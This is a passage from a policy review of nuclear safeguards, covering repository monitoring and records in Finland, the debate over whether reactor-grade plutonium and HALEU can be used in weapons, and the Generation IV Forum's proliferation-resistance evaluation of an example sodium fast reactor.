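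Lindgren and colleagues go further and say that seismic and similar data should not serve as safeguards evidence at all, because experts can disagree about what a signal means and nobody has agreed on what level should count as suspicious. The two papers, both co-authored by Okko, disagree less than they seem to, because an unexplained blast is a good reason to send an inspector even though it does not prove that a state is digging up plutonium.

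They also doubt that inspectors could detect an opened canister by the krypton-85 gas it would release. Krypton-85 has a half-life of 10.75 years, so fuel cooled for 40 years retains only about 8% of it. Reprocessing plants elsewhere in Europe have also raised the background level.

How to monitor the rock independently is therefore still unresolved. The question will still matter after the tunnels close, because the plutonium will remain under safeguards. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories in the US proposed ending verification of buried fuel once it is out of reach, but Lindgren and colleagues say current safeguards agreements would not allow this.

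### Records for people not yet born

Once the fuel is out of reach, inspectors will depend on records. The licence requires Posiva to specify and store the essential data so that the state can use them after closure. Honkamaa and colleagues want each inspectorate to keep whatever archive it needs. If the inspectorates share a database, they must all be able to trust that nobody has altered it.

A full record would also help a thief, since it would show which canisters contain the most plutonium and where they are. Keeping the record secret protects the site, but a secret archive in one office is easier to lose or forget. In 2021 the inspectorates still had to discuss how to share data and store them long term.

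Separating the records could ease the conflict. Future inspectors will need the measurements and the position of each canister, but not the guards' routines or alarm details, which will be obsolete by then. Canister positions will remain sensitive, so each generation will have to decide who may see them.

### The same conflicts elsewhere

Other nuclear facilities have similar conflicts, and some have found workable answers:

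| Competing needs | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency exits and access control | Locked doors that block emergency access | Plan escape routes and locks together |
| Inspectors' access and radiation limits | Shielded cells at Rokkasho | Trace the pipes before the cells close |
| Inspectors' access and secrecy | Small reactor designs shown to the IAEA | Isolated network and restricted meetings |
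| Shared cameras and independent evidence | Cameras serving several parties at J-MOX | Joint approval and work on authentication before installation |
| Shared power and continuous records | IAEA cameras at power reactors | Separate backup supply |
| Few openings and cables for instruments | Containment walls at power reactors | Passages built in from the start |

The door example is the least specific. Sarah Case Lackner of the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP) raised it at an expert seminar, and VCDNP's summary of the seminar, *Safety, Security, and Safeguards (3S) by Design for Small Modular Reactors* (2025), does not name a plant where the example occurred.

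Thick walls and few openings suit safety, security and safeguards, but the three can conflict where people and cables have to get through. Small reactors make this harder, and Whitlock and colleagues expect the reactors' tight layouts to put inspectors and cameras closer to radiation. Timing can also cause conflict, as at J-MOX, where safeguards equipment has to wait for safety approval.

The location of the encapsulation plant affects how much safeguards work is needed. Sweden plans to build its plant and repository in different places, so sealed casks will have to travel between them almost every day for decades. According to *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators*, a 2017 Sandia paper on seals that the operator could attach and remove, sending an inspector to do this for every seal would be an onerous burden on the IAEA. Finland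 avoids most of this problem because its plant stands above the repository.

### One team or three?

The main argument for a single design team is that it would find such conflicts while the design is still cheap to change. A security specialist who wants a door locked and a safety specialist who needs it as a fire exit should at least see the same floor plan.

A joint team can also notice when one measurement serves two purposes. SKB, the Swedish waste company, needs to know how much heat its fuel gives off and has designed a measuring station that safeguards inspectors could share. But the new measurements may differ slightly from the figures Sweden has already declared to the IAEA and Euratom. If safety and safeguards specialists work separately, they could end up with two sets of figures for the same fuel. Lindgren and colleagues want the two sets to be consistent.

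There is little evidence on cost. At the VCDNP seminar, Alexis Trahan of the IAEA cited industry data showing that retrofitting safeguards equipment can raise costs by 15–30%, but it is unclear from the summary which costs these are. If they are the capital cost of a hypothetical $10 billion power station, the increase would be at least $1.5 billion, which is hard to believe when Canada expects to re-equip 19 reactors for several million. For a safeguards budget of 0.1% of that capital cost, or $10 million, the increase would be $1.5–3 million, which is more plausible but a much weaker argument for reorganising a design team.

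The first argument against full integration is that IAEA inspectors must stay independent. They cannot let a team run by the state or the operator decide what counts as adequate evidence. The operator also should not know exactly how small a discrepancy the inspectors can detect. Security planners, meanwhile, cannot share the design basis threat with every pipe designer or foreign inspector.

A single team might also neglect safeguards. Whitlock and colleagues observe that safety and economics drive reactor design, while designers tend to see safeguards as a task for the end of the project. Under one manager and one budget, the safeguards specialist could easily lose every argument, whereas a separate team can at least object in writing. Whitlock and colleagues recommend involving a safeguards expert either directly in the design or as a reviewer. A reviewer who does not report to the project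 manager would have more freedom to object.

STUK supervises safety, security and safeguards in Finland. Posiva has discussed the repository's layout for years with the three inspectorates, STUK, the Commission and the IAEA, which have also worked on a joint list of equipment requirements. According to *Potential SG equipment infrastructure for the Geological Repository in Finland*, the inspectorates chose the possible measures so that each could still draw independent conclusions.

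This approach seems better than one team with a single opinion or three teams that meet after construction. It may be hard to copy, though, because Posiva knew its site, regulator and fuel from the beginning, while a company designing a reactor for export may know none of them.

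## Reactor-grade plutonium: can material be made useless for weapons?

In Finland, inspectors will measure every fuel assembly before burial because the plutonium inside will outlast their seals and cameras. These safeguards would matter far less if nobody could make a weapon from that plutonium. Several physicists and a former deputy head of the IAEA have argued that plutonium from power reactors is nearly unusable in weapons. The US government disagrees, citing a nuclear test it conducted in 1962.

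Engineers call a barrier of this kind proliferation resistance. The standard definition, from the IAEA report *Proliferation Resistance Fundamentals for Future Nuclear Energy Systems* (STR-332, 2002), is the characteristic of a nuclear energy system that makes it harder for a state to acquire nuclear weapons by diverting nuclear material, producing it without declaring it, or misusing technology.

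STR-332 separates intrinsic features, which come from a system's technical design, from extrinsic measures, such as treaties and inspections, which come from states' decisions and promises. In the excerpt in *Nuclear Proliferation*, intrinsic features include those that make extrinsic measures easier to apply. A cable passage for an IAEA camera therefore counts as intrinsic, although it does not change the nuclear material.

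In a position paper, Britain's National Nuclear Laboratory (NNL, 2019) notes that some current systems depend on institutions to control access to nuclear material, and suggests designs that avoid producing or separating high-quality material. Plutonium is a good test of this idea because its quality depends on how long the fuel stays in the reactor.

### What time in a reactor does

Reactor fuel is mostly uranium-238. When a uranium-238 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it soon decays into plutonium-239, the isotope that weapon makers prefer. (Isotopes are forms of an element with different numbers of neutrons.) If the fuel stays in the reactor, some of the plutonium-239 absorbs more neutrons and becomes plutonium-240, 241 and 242. Plutonium-238 also builds up, by a separate route starting with uranium-235.

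The US Department of Energy grades plutonium by its share of plutonium-240. Weapons-grade material has less than 7%, fuel-grade from 7% to just under 19%, and reactor-grade 19% or more. The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office's *Plutonium Isotopics*, a paper for an IAEA symposium in 1997, gives typical compositions for spent fuel. Burnup here is in thousands of megawatt-days per tonne:

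| Source of the plutonium | Burnup | Pu-239 | Pu-240 | Pu-241 | Pu-242 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-grade, for comparison | Low | About 93% | Under 7% | Little | Little |
| Early gas-cooled reactor | 3.6 | 77.9% | 18.1% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| Heavy water reactor, such as CANDU | 7.5 | 66.4% | 26.9% | 5.1% | 1.5% |
| Boiling water reactor | 27.5 | 59.8% | 23.7% | 10.6% | 3.3% |
| Pressurised water reactor | 33.0 | 56.0% | 24.1% | 12.8% | 5.4% |

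The gas-cooled reactor's plutonium is only fuel-grade by the American definition, even though it comes from the normal operation of a power station.

The US Department of Energy's *Reactor-Grade and Weapons-Grade Plutonium in Nuclear Explosives* (1997) describes three problems that the extra isotopes in reactor-grade plutonium cause for a weapon-maker. Plutonium-240 often splits spontaneously and releases neutrons, which can start the chain reaction too early and weaken the explosion. Plutonium-238 decays quickly and gives off heat. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241, which exposes anyone handling the material to gamma rays. Half of the plutonium-241 decays in about 14 years, so the gamma radiation increases while the plutonium is in storage.

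### The case for a real barrier

People who regard reactor-grade plutonium as a serious obstacle to weapons generally reason like this:

1. A reactor that runs normally to make electricity produces plutonium with a large share of the troublesome isotopes.
2. Those isotopes would make a weapon hot, radioactive and unpredictable.
3. Armed forces need weapons they can store and rely on, and no state is known to have put reactor-grade plutonium in its arsenal.
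4. A state that wants weapons will therefore find better material, so civil plutonium adds little to the danger.

Alexander DeVolpi, a retired reactor physicist from Argonne National Laboratory, defended this position in a two-part review for *Physics and Society* in 2015. He considers material suitable for a weapon only if a country can manufacture the weapon, test it and produce it for its arsenal. Pellaud, a former deputy head of the IAEA, is a little more cautious in *Proliferation aspects of plutonium recycling* (2002). He thinks plutonium from light water reactors cannot easily be used in explosive devices, and that it is practically unusable after it has been used in a reactor again.

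Kessler, a retired scientist from the Karlsruhe research centre in Germany, made the strongest claim. According to DeVolpi, Kessler calculated that plutonium from light water reactor fuel with a burnup of 35,000 to 58,000 megawatt-days per tonne would give off too much heat for a weapon to be possible. Two other physicists, Marsh and Stanford, call the fear of reactor-grade plutonium "overblown" in the Science Council for Global Initiatives' *Bombs, Reprocessing, and Reactor-Grade Plutonium*.

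### How well the steps hold

Normal operation produces mostly high-burnup plutonium. In October 1996, about 97% of the plutonium in light water reactor fuel under safeguards came from fuel with a burnup above 15,000 megawatt-days per tonne. But at least 800 kg, or 100 significant quantities, was weapons-grade or at the lower end of fuel-grade. This plutonium had accumulated without any weapons purpose, because operators unload parts of a reactor's first core early and remove damaged fuel. In the early 1970s, the owner of the Dresden-2 reactor in the United States discharged the reactor's entire first core because fuel rods were leaking. The core contained a few hundred kilograms of plutonium, 89–95% of it plutonium-239.

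The quality of the plutonium depends partly on how the operator runs the reactor, and a state could deliberately shorten the irradiation. Inspectors have to check that it has not done so, so this intrinsic feature works only alongside an extrinsic measure.

The Department of Energy accepts that the isotopes in reactor-grade plutonium cause difficulties but considers none of them prohibitive. It concluded in 1997 that advanced nuclear powers could use the material to build weapons broadly comparable to their existing ones, and that even a state or group using first-generation technology could get a reliable yield of one or a few kilotons. A one-kiloton explosion would have a destruction radius about a third that of the Hiroshima bomb, and so destroy about a ninth of the area. DeVolpi repeats the figure for the radius and concedes that such a device is possible in theory, so he and the department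 disagree more about how likely anyone is to build one than about whether it could be built.

Kessler's calculation contradicts the department. The department can draw on secret test data, which makes its judgement hard for outsiders to check but better informed. Kessler had to assume hypothetical weapons, so his limit may not apply to others. Even if his limit is right, it leaves out a lot of fuel. The typical pressurised water reactor fuel in the Australian table falls just short of 35,000 megawatt-days per tonne, and CANDU fuel reaches less than a quarter of that.

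J. Carson Mark, who headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos from 1947 to 1972, examined whether terrorists or a state on the threshold of having weapons, both less demanding users than an army, could get a significantly damaging explosion from reactor-grade plutonium. His article, first published in 1993, was reissued as *Explosive Properties of Reactor-Grade Plutonium* (Mark, von Hippel and Lyman, 2009). Hannum, Marsh and Stanford (2005), in *Purex and Pyro are Not the Same*, favour recycling plutonium but accept his warning that poor material might well produce a "fizzle", an explosion far weaker than intended, which terrorists could still use effectively.

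DeVolpi recalls Mark telling him that "You can't design around predetonation", meaning a chain reaction that starts too early. This need not contradict Mark's view that reactor-grade plutonium can be used in weapons, because a weapon may be too unreliable for an arsenal and still destroy the centre of a city.

No one in this debate disputes that states prefer weapons-grade plutonium, but that preference shows only what states do when they have a choice. The Department of Energy points out that every state with plutonium weapons chose to make weapons-grade plutonium for them, and that in the 1980s the United States considered spending billions of dollars on a plant to upgrade reactor-grade material. DeVolpi takes that cost as a measure of how poorly suited reactor-grade material is to weapons. Jones (2013) replies in *What Was the Pu-240 Content of the Plutonium Used* that no country is known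 to have made a weapon from neptunium either, and nobody doubts that it could be done.

### What exploded in Nevada

The American test should have settled whether reactor-grade plutonium can explode, but it led to a new argument. The government disclosed the test in 1977, and the US Department of Energy's *Additional Information Concerning Underground Nuclear Weapon Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium* added a few details in 1994. The test was successful, with a yield of less than 20 kilotons. Britain had supplied the plutonium under a 1958 defence agreement. The department kept the plutonium's composition secret to avoid helping anyone trying to build a weapon.

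In 1962, however, American officials called any plutonium with more than 7% plutonium-240 reactor-grade. They introduced the fuel-grade category only in the 1970s, and the department has not made clear which definition it was using. Jones collected the rival estimates, including one from the World Nuclear Association, an industry body:

| Estimate by | Plutonium-240 in the test material |
|---|---|
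| Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office, 1997 | Fuel-grade, probably nearer 7% than 19% |
| Pellaud, 2002 | 12% |
| Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office, 2006 | 14–18% |
| World Nuclear Association | About 13–14% |
| Jones, 2013 | 20–23% |

Pellaud's figure is based on a private communication from an unnamed source. Jones instead reconstructs why the United States, which had eight plutonium production reactors at Hanford, would have needed British plutonium.

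In October 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission asked Hanford for 11 kg of plutonium containing 20% plutonium-240. Making it required leaving fuel in the reactor far longer than usual, and the fuel elements kept rupturing. Hanford stopped trying in 1959, after making about 10 kg with 15% plutonium-240. Britain's military reactors at Calder Hall and Chapelcross mainly made weapons-grade plutonium, but their operators also ran trials to see how long fuel for the new civil power stations could last. Jones calculates that by mid-1962 these trials had produced kilograms of plutonium with 20–23% plutonium-240. Mark said in 1993 that the 1962 US nuclear test used plutonium with the highest plutonium-240 content available.

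This is a good argument against 12% or 14%, since the Americans already had 15% of their own, but it is less conclusive about 20–23%. Thirty-six tests in 1962 fit the published description, the earliest on 30 January, and fuel removed in time for a January test would have spent less time in the reactor than Jones assumes. His estimate also depends on a remark that Mark made three decades later.

DeVolpi cites a 1953 British test series as evidence that reactor-grade plutonium gave unacceptable results. But he puts the plutonium-239 content at 87–91%, which would make the material fuel-grade today.

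If the material used in 1962 was fuel-grade, nobody has publicly demonstrated an explosion with what the United States now calls reactor-grade plutonium. Even 23% would be less than in the fuel that modern reactors discharge, which Jones puts at the equivalent of over 30%. But the Department of Energy says it bases its conclusion on its whole record of nuclear tests and its ability to predict results, rather than on one explosion. Evidence that the 1962 figure was 14% instead of 22% would therefore weaken a popular example more than the department's conclusion.

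### One rule, with one exception

The IAEA does not use these grades. It sets the significant quantity of plutonium at 8 kg, whether it comes from a weapons reactor or a power station, and classes both as direct-use material, which a state could use in a nuclear explosive without further enrichment or irradiation. According to the Australian paper, all plutonium isotopes can fission when fast neutrons hit them, so in theory someone could build an explosive from any grade, though its yield might be unpredictable.

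The rule also fits the definition of a significant quantity, which depends only on whether the possibility of making a nuclear explosive can be ruled out. That is a much lower threshold than DeVolpi's test of whether a military would accept the resulting weapon.

The only exception is plutonium containing 80% or more plutonium-238, which gives off so much heat that, in the Department of Energy's judgement, nobody could realistically use it in a weapon. Plutonium can therefore be denatured, meaning made useless for weapons by its mix of isotopes, but only with an extreme mix. In the Australian table, the four listed isotopes account for 98.3% of the plutonium from a pressurised water reactor, which leaves at most 1.7% for plutonium-238. Raising that share to 80% would take about 3.9 kg of pure plutonium-238 for each kilogram of reactor plutonium. The 6.4 tonnes that Rokkasho would separate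 in a year at full capacity would need 25 tonnes, far more than anyone produces. The resulting mixture would also be a poor reactor fuel.

Robert Selden, an American weapon designer, called the concept of denatured plutonium "fallacious" in 1976. The official position on any mixture that a power company might use has not changed since.

Pellaud and the Australian office both wanted the IAEA to distinguish between grades of plutonium, but for different reasons. Pellaud proposed three categories so that controls would better reflect the risk. The Australian office wanted stricter checks on low-burnup plutonium, without relaxing the rules for the rest. In 1997 the IAEA aimed to detect the loss of a significant quantity from spent fuel within three months. The office suggested one month for low-burnup fuel, because it is less radioactive, so a state could process it behind thinner shielding.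 It also proposed raising the required chance of detection by one level, for example from 20% to 50%, or from 50% to 90%.

Some people opposed any distinction because it might make reactor-grade plutonium look harmless and lead to pressure for weaker controls. The Australian office correctly answered that weaker controls need not follow, but a power company with a large stock of plutonium would have an obvious reason to ask for them. The proposal to tighten checks on low-burnup fuel avoids that problem and would have affected only about 3% of the plutonium in light water reactor fuel.

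### States, terrorists and time

The National Academies' *Proliferation Risk in Nuclear Fuel Cycles* (2011) notes that STR-332 defines proliferation resistance only with respect to states. A feature can therefore count as proliferation-resistant and still do little against theft. Plutonium's isotopic composition also affects states and terrorists quite differently.

A state that controls its reactor can avoid the extra isotopes by unloading fuel early. It can also build a separate reactor or an enrichment plant. These options support the claim that a patient government would not choose reactor-grade plutonium, but a government in a crisis might not wait. The foreword to *Reactor-Grade Plutonium and Nuclear Weapons* (Jones, 2018) warns of an arms race in Northeast Asia or the Middle East in which countries turn to the plutonium in their existing spent fuel.

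Terrorists cannot choose how to run a reactor, so they would have to use whatever plutonium they could steal. They would need only one explosion, and a disappointing yield would matter less to them than to a state. Hannum and colleagues consider a terrorist plutonium bomb a remote prospect because the task is so complex, but they still want safeguards on recycled material. The Department of Energy warns that the theft of separated plutonium, whether weapons-grade or reactor-grade, would be a grave security risk. The isotopic mix of stored plutonium therefore does very little to reduce the need for guards. In spent fuel, intense radiation from the surrounding fission products protects the plutonium from thieves, but reprocessing removes those products.

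The extra isotopes would mainly delay a state seeking a weapon, and nobody has published a reliable figure for how long. The IAEA's conversion times do not vary with the plutonium's grade. The delay helps only if someone detects the diversion and acts on it. The isotopes do not help with detection, so a designer who relied on them would still need the cameras, seals and measurement points.

### Recycling makes plutonium worse, but separates it first

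Countries that recycle plutonium make it into MOX fuel and put it back into a reactor. Reusing the plutonium degrades it further, usually to 30% plutonium-240 or more, and Pellaud considers this a contribution to non-proliferation.

A plant has to separate plutonium from spent fuel before recycling it, though, which by the IAEA's estimates cuts the time a state would need to make weapon components from months to weeks. Recycling therefore shortens the time available for detection before it makes the plutonium any less suitable for weapons. Japan plans for J-MOX to make fuel with 2 tonnes of separated plutonium, or 250 significant quantities, in fiscal 2030. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation also lists China, France and India among the countries that reprocess spent fuel.

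The trade-off is different for plutonium that has already left a weapons programme, because irradiating it would make an existing stock less attractive for weapons. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14302, which directed the Department of Energy to halt most of its programme for diluting and disposing of this surplus plutonium and to offer it to industry as fuel for advanced reactors. Until the fuel was irradiated, companies would be handling weapons-grade plutonium and would need security to match.

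American law bars defence uses of plutonium from licensed commercial reactors. This is an extrinsic measure, so it works equally well however suitable the plutonium is for weapons.

### Uranium just below the line

Diluting uranium works much better than denaturing plutonium. Uranium-238 is plentiful, and a state needs an enrichment plant to remove it because it cannot be separated chemically. Most of today's power reactors use fuel with less than 5% uranium-235, which cannot be used directly in a weapon. It is difficult to determine how far enrichment can rise before dilution no longer prevents weapons use.

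International practice sets the threshold at 20% enrichment, and the IAEA's figures change abruptly there, although the physics barely changes between 19.75% and 20%. At 19.75%, a significant quantity is 75 kg of uranium-235, contained in about 380 kg of uranium. At 20%, it is 25 kg, contained in 125 kg of uranium, and the estimated conversion time for fresh oxide falls from 3–12 months to 1–3 weeks.

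This matters for new reactors because many designs need high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), often enriched to just below 20%. Kemp, Lyman and colleagues argued in *Science* in June 2024 that the practical limit for weapons is lower than 20%. Edwin Lyman and his co-author Frank von Hippel had both worked with Mark's analysis of plutonium. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Analysis Published in Science Finds High Assay Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel* (2024) stated more bluntly that HALEU can be used directly to make nuclear weapons.

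Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, objected to the proposal to lower the civil limit to 10% or 12%. They argued that showing a weapon is conceivable does not settle the matter, and that governments should weigh the risk against what reactors would lose under a lower limit. The American Nuclear Society's *Open letter to Science* (2024) also raised concerns about the article, while agreeing that the risks need continual evaluation.

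The disagreement resembles the one over plutonium, since one side asks what is possible and the other asks what is practical. But a government can set a limit on enrichment, and the right level may depend on the reactor. Hruby, writing as head of the US National Nuclear Security Administration in *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Issues Statement on Understanding and Assessing the Risks* (2025), listed reactor type, enrichment, quantity and fuel form as important factors and was finalising plans to commission a study from the National Academies, according to IPFM's *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025).

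Quantity is the easiest of these to overlook. Lyman (2025), in *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium*, reports that projects need from hundreds of kilograms to tens of tonnes of HALEU. Ten tonnes at 19.75% enrichment would contain 26 significant quantities under the IAEA's present rule, or 79 under its stricter figure for highly enriched uranium. Lyman proposes placing large enough amounts in the highest security category.

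A vendor has to choose an enrichment level long before governments settle these questions. If governments later lowered the limit to 12%, a sealed microreactor designed for 19.75% would need a larger core or more frequent replacement, and might no longer fit in its shipping containers.

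## The Generation IV Forum's evaluation of an example fast reactor

A state looking for a route to a weapon would consider how good the plutonium was, how difficult the route was, how long it would take and whether inspectors would notice. Experts from the intergovernmental Generation IV International Forum developed a method for comparing routes on all these points. They tested it on an imaginary site with four fast reactors and a plant that recycles their fuel.

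### Six reactor types and a missing yardstick

The US Department of Energy launched the forum in 2000, and nine countries signed its charter the following year. By 2009 it had twelve member countries and one international member, according to the Generation IV International Forum's *2009 Annual Report* (2010). Members proposed more than a hundred nuclear systems, and the forum selected six, as the French safety institute IRSN's *Review of Generation IV Nuclear Energy Systems* (2015) reports.

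Three of the six Generation IV reactor types are fast reactors, cooled by sodium, lead or gas. They have no water or graphite to slow neutrons, and some designs can make more plutonium than they consume. The others are the molten salt reactor, the very-high-temperature reactor (with fuel in pebbles or blocks) and the supercritical water reactor, which runs hotter and at higher pressure than today's water-cooled plants.

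The Generation IV International Forum wanted these systems to be "the least desirable route" for anyone seeking weapons material, but it had no accepted way to measure that. In December 2002 it set up a working group to devise one. The group published its method in 2006, tested it in 2007 and 2008, and updated it in 2011 in *Evaluation Methodology for Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection* (Revision 6).

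### From a threat to a set of ratings

Analysts first specify a challenge, which covers who the adversary is, what it can do, what it wants and how it will try to get it. They do not estimate how likely an attempt is. To work out how the system would respond, they divide the site into parts, list the materials and equipment an adversary might target, and trace pathways, which are sequences of actions leading to the adversary's goal. Finally, they rate each pathway and look for the most vulnerable ones.

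For a state seeking weapons, the method has six measures:

- Technical difficulty: how hard the pathway is, given the skills and handling equipment it demands.
- Cost: the money and staff the state would have to invest, including any new facilities.
- Time: the minimum time the whole project needs, usually up to the point where the material is ready for making a weapon.
- Material type: how useful the material would be in an explosive.
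- Detection probability: the cumulative chance that somebody detects the actions along the pathway.
- Detection resource efficiency: how efficiently inspectors use staff, equipment and money to safeguard the system.

The first four depend mainly on intrinsic features, and the two detection measures also depend on extrinsic ones such as inspections. Revision 6 suggests a scale for each but lets analysts choose their own:

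| Measure and example unit | Very low | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical difficulty (chance of technical failure) | 0–5% | 5–25% | 25–75% | 75–95% | 95–100% |
| Cost (yearly share of military budget) | 0–5% | 5–25% | 25–75% | 75–100% | Over 100% |
| Time | 0–3 months | 3–12 months | 1–10 years | 10–30 years | Over 30 years |
| Material type | Highly enriched uranium | Weapons-grade plutonium | Reactor-grade plutonium | "Deep-burn" plutonium | Low-enriched uranium |
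| Detection probability | 0–5% | 5–25% | 25–75% | 75–95% | 95–100% |
| Detection efficiency (gigawatt-years of electricity per inspector-day) | Under 0.01 | 0.01–0.04 | 0.04–0.1 | 0.1–0.3 | Over 0.3 |

("Deep-burn" plutonium is recycled material with an even less convenient mix of isotopes. The working group notes that it remains usable in a weapon.)

A high rating on any line is good for non-proliferation, although the last line can be misleading. A pebble-bed reactor may score badly on it because inspectors must track so many small items, even though those items also make its fuel tedious to divert. The working group lists this among the drawbacks of the unit.

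Three measures apply to theft and sabotage. The probability of adversary success is the chance that attackers complete a pathway and cause the intended harm. Consequences are the effects if they succeed, such as the amount and quality of stolen material or the spread of a radioactive release. Physical protection resources are the staff, capabilities and money needed to stop them. Risk is the probability of success multiplied by the consequences, and designers aim to keep it low with fewer resources.

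### An imaginary site with real quantities

The test case was the Example Sodium Fast Reactor (ESFR). The Generation IV International Forum's *Overview of PR&PP Case Study for the Example Sodium Cooled Fast Reactor* (2011) describes four identical reactors, each producing 350 megawatts of electricity. The reactors stand beside stores for their own fuel and for spent fuel from light water reactors, a building where workers wash sodium off used fuel assemblies, and a fuel cycle plant.

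The plant uses pyroprocessing, which separates metals with molten salt and an electric current instead of acid. Plutonium comes out mixed with some uranium and with other transuranics, the elements heavier than uranium. Machines in shielded cells cast this metal into new fuel.

Each year the plant makes 136 fresh assemblies containing about 3,000 kg of transuranics. About 8.8 kg of this mixture contains 8 kg of plutonium, which is one significant quantity, so a year's fuel contains about 340 significant quantities. The study assumed 10 material balance areas and 27 key measurement points, with cameras, tag readers and radiation detectors. A typical light water reactor needs one area and seven points.

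The adversary was the host state, which had the abilities of a developed industrial country and needed at least one significant quantity of plutonium. Boyer (2009), in *Implications for Advanced Safeguards Derived from PR&PP Case Study Results*, adds that the state was assumed to have a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. Four subgroups of experts each examined one threat: diversion, misuse, breakout and theft.

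### Diversion and misuse

The diversion subgroup chose five targets and generated ten pathways. In two of the pathways, the state hides ingots of the mixed metal in containers that normally carry something else out of the fuel cycle plant. The two use different containers and exits.

The misuse subgroup identified six ways to misuse the site's equipment or know-how and analysed one. The state irradiates uranium targets in a reactor and recovers the plutonium in a secret plant elsewhere. The experts judged these pathways as follows:

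| Measure | Diversion, one exit | Diversion, another exit | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical difficulty | Low | Low | Medium |
| Cost | Very low | Very low | Very low |
| Time | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Material type | Medium (reactor-grade) | Medium (reactor-grade) | Low (weapons-grade) |
| Detection probability | Medium | High | Low to high |
| Detection efficiency | High | High | Low to high |

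On the Revision 6 scale, the diversion would take between one and ten years, cost less than 5% of the military budget and have a 5–25% chance of failing for technical reasons. Cost and technical difficulty would therefore do little to stop this state, and protection would have to depend mostly on detection.

The detection rating for misuse covers everything from 5% to 95%, which is of little use to a designer. It came from judging the pathway in 11 steps. Revision 6 gives a formula for combining such steps if detection at each one is independent:

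*P* = 1 − (1 − *P*₁)(1 − *P*₂) … (1 − *P*ₙ)

The experts' ratings for the 11 steps combine to between 38% and 99.6%, or medium to very high, when each band is given the middle value listed in Revision 6. The published range is lower at both ends. The experts may have let the most important steps decide the result, or they may have doubted that the steps were independent. Such doubt would be a good reason for caution, because a trick that defeats a camera once may work again.

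The diversion ratings also depend on equipment that nobody had designed. A reprocessing plant that uses acid can measure its input in an accountancy tank with an uncertainty of 0.3–1%. Boyer points out that a pyroprocessing plant has no such tank, and an inspector who relied on the operator's computer estimates would face an uncertainty of 3–10%. The ESFR plant receives about 2,680 kg of transuranics a year in its own reactors' spent fuel. A 3% error that ran in the same direction all year would come to 80 kg, or nine significant quantities. Inspectors could not detect a missing ingot from the accounts, so they would need good cameras and detectors at the exits.

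Boyer also complained that the IAEA could not tell whether someone had removed single rods from spent fuel. The scanner developed for Finland's repository has since solved much of that problem for light water reactor fuel.

### Breakout and theft

A state that breaks out stops hiding and openly makes weapons. In one of the study's pathways, it takes stockpiled fresh fuel and separates the plutonium in a secret plant. The state could abandon its commitments at once, work secretly and abandon them only if caught, or work secretly and abandon them on a planned date.

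The experts concluded that breakout is less a separate pathway than a change in how a state pursues diversion or misuse. Time matters most in breakout, so Whitlock, Inoue and colleagues (2012), in *Proliferation Resistance of a Hypothetical Sodium Fast Reactor*, ranked four strategies by how long the state would need after breaking out. A longer time helps only if other governments use it to respond. Bari, Peterson and colleagues (2009), in *Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection Evaluation Methodology Development and Applications*, acknowledge that the global response and foreign policy matter, but the evaluation method leaves them out.

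For theft, the analysts assumed that a military-trained group of twelve outsiders with one insider would launch a surprise assault to steal ingots from a shielded cell. They estimated the chance of detection and the delay at each stage, then used software called EASI to calculate the attackers' chance of success for different response times. The forum's overview gives no final ratings for theft or breakout.

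At this early stage, the analysts treated the attackers' chance of success as one minus the chance that guards interrupt them. This assumes that guards who arrive in time always win, which is optimistic against thirteen trained attackers.

Guards can prevent theft even after attackers reach the material, as long as they stop them from getting away with it, but to prevent sabotage they have to keep attackers from reaching the equipment. At the ESFR, the two kinds of target are close together, and guards could not tell in time which one the attackers wanted. The analysts in the theft study concluded that the site would need strong detection at the perimeter and should make good use of the thick walls that already shield the cells.

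### Four cores, almost no difference

The case study was also meant to show whether the method could help designers choose between options. Its authors varied the conversion ratio, which compares the transuranics a core makes with those it uses up. Below 1, the reactor is a net consumer:

| Conversion ratio | Transuranics in the fresh fuel | Change per reactor per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 58.5% | 241 kg less |
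| 0.73 (reference) | 22.1% | 82 kg less |
| 1.00 | 14.4% | 1 kg more |
| 1.12 | 19.3% | 33 kg more |

The misuse subgroup gave the 0.73 and 0.22 cores the same overall rating on all six measures. The 0.22 core runs for 6.6 months between refuellings instead of 12, which lowered the time rating for one of the 11 steps but not for the whole pathway. The diversion subgroup did not analyse the variants in detail, because it expected them to change little except the isotopes in the stolen material.

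The cores may be equally easy to misuse, since the state supplies its own uranium targets. But the scale is also coarse, rating both a two-year and a nine-year pathway "medium" for time. Bari and colleagues write that the method distinguishes how design choices affect proliferation resistance, but the ratings for these two cores do not demonstrate this, even though one core consumes nearly three times as much transuranic material as the other.

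### Why there is no overall grade

The working group refuses to add the measures together, because any total depends on what the adversary wants. In the ESFR results, diversion is easier than misuse, but misuse yields material better suited to weapons. If "low" scores 2 and "medium" scores 3, and only technical difficulty and material type are counted, diversion and misuse both total 5. If difficulty counts double, diversion scores 7 and misuse 8, so diversion looks like the weak point. If material type counts double instead, the scores are reversed and misuse looks like the weak point.

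Analysts can still rank some pathways. The two diversion routes have identical ratings except that inspectors are more likely to detect one of them, so a state would have no reason to choose it. The working group calls the pathways that remain after such comparisons the efficient frontier, and choosing among them requires a judgement about the state's priorities.

A profile is less convenient than a grade for a minister or an investor, but it is more useful to an engineer, who could not work out from a total of 16 out of 30 which exit needed a better detector.

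### How far to trust the experts

*A Qualitative Assessment of Diversion Scenarios for an Example Sodium Fast Reactor* describes the case study as a two-year exercise. Most of the study's ratings are expert judgements. The working group warns in Revision 6 that informal consultation often gives "demonstrably biased or otherwise flawed answers", and cites studies in which experts underestimated their own uncertainty or followed their colleagues.

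The group recommends a formal process of training the experts, wording the questions carefully, recording each person's reasoning and examining disagreements before combining the answers. Such exercises can involve hundreds of experts and cost millions of dollars, so the group wants a smaller version. Bari and colleagues found detection probability especially hard to judge without calculation, which is a problem because the ESFR depends on it heavily.

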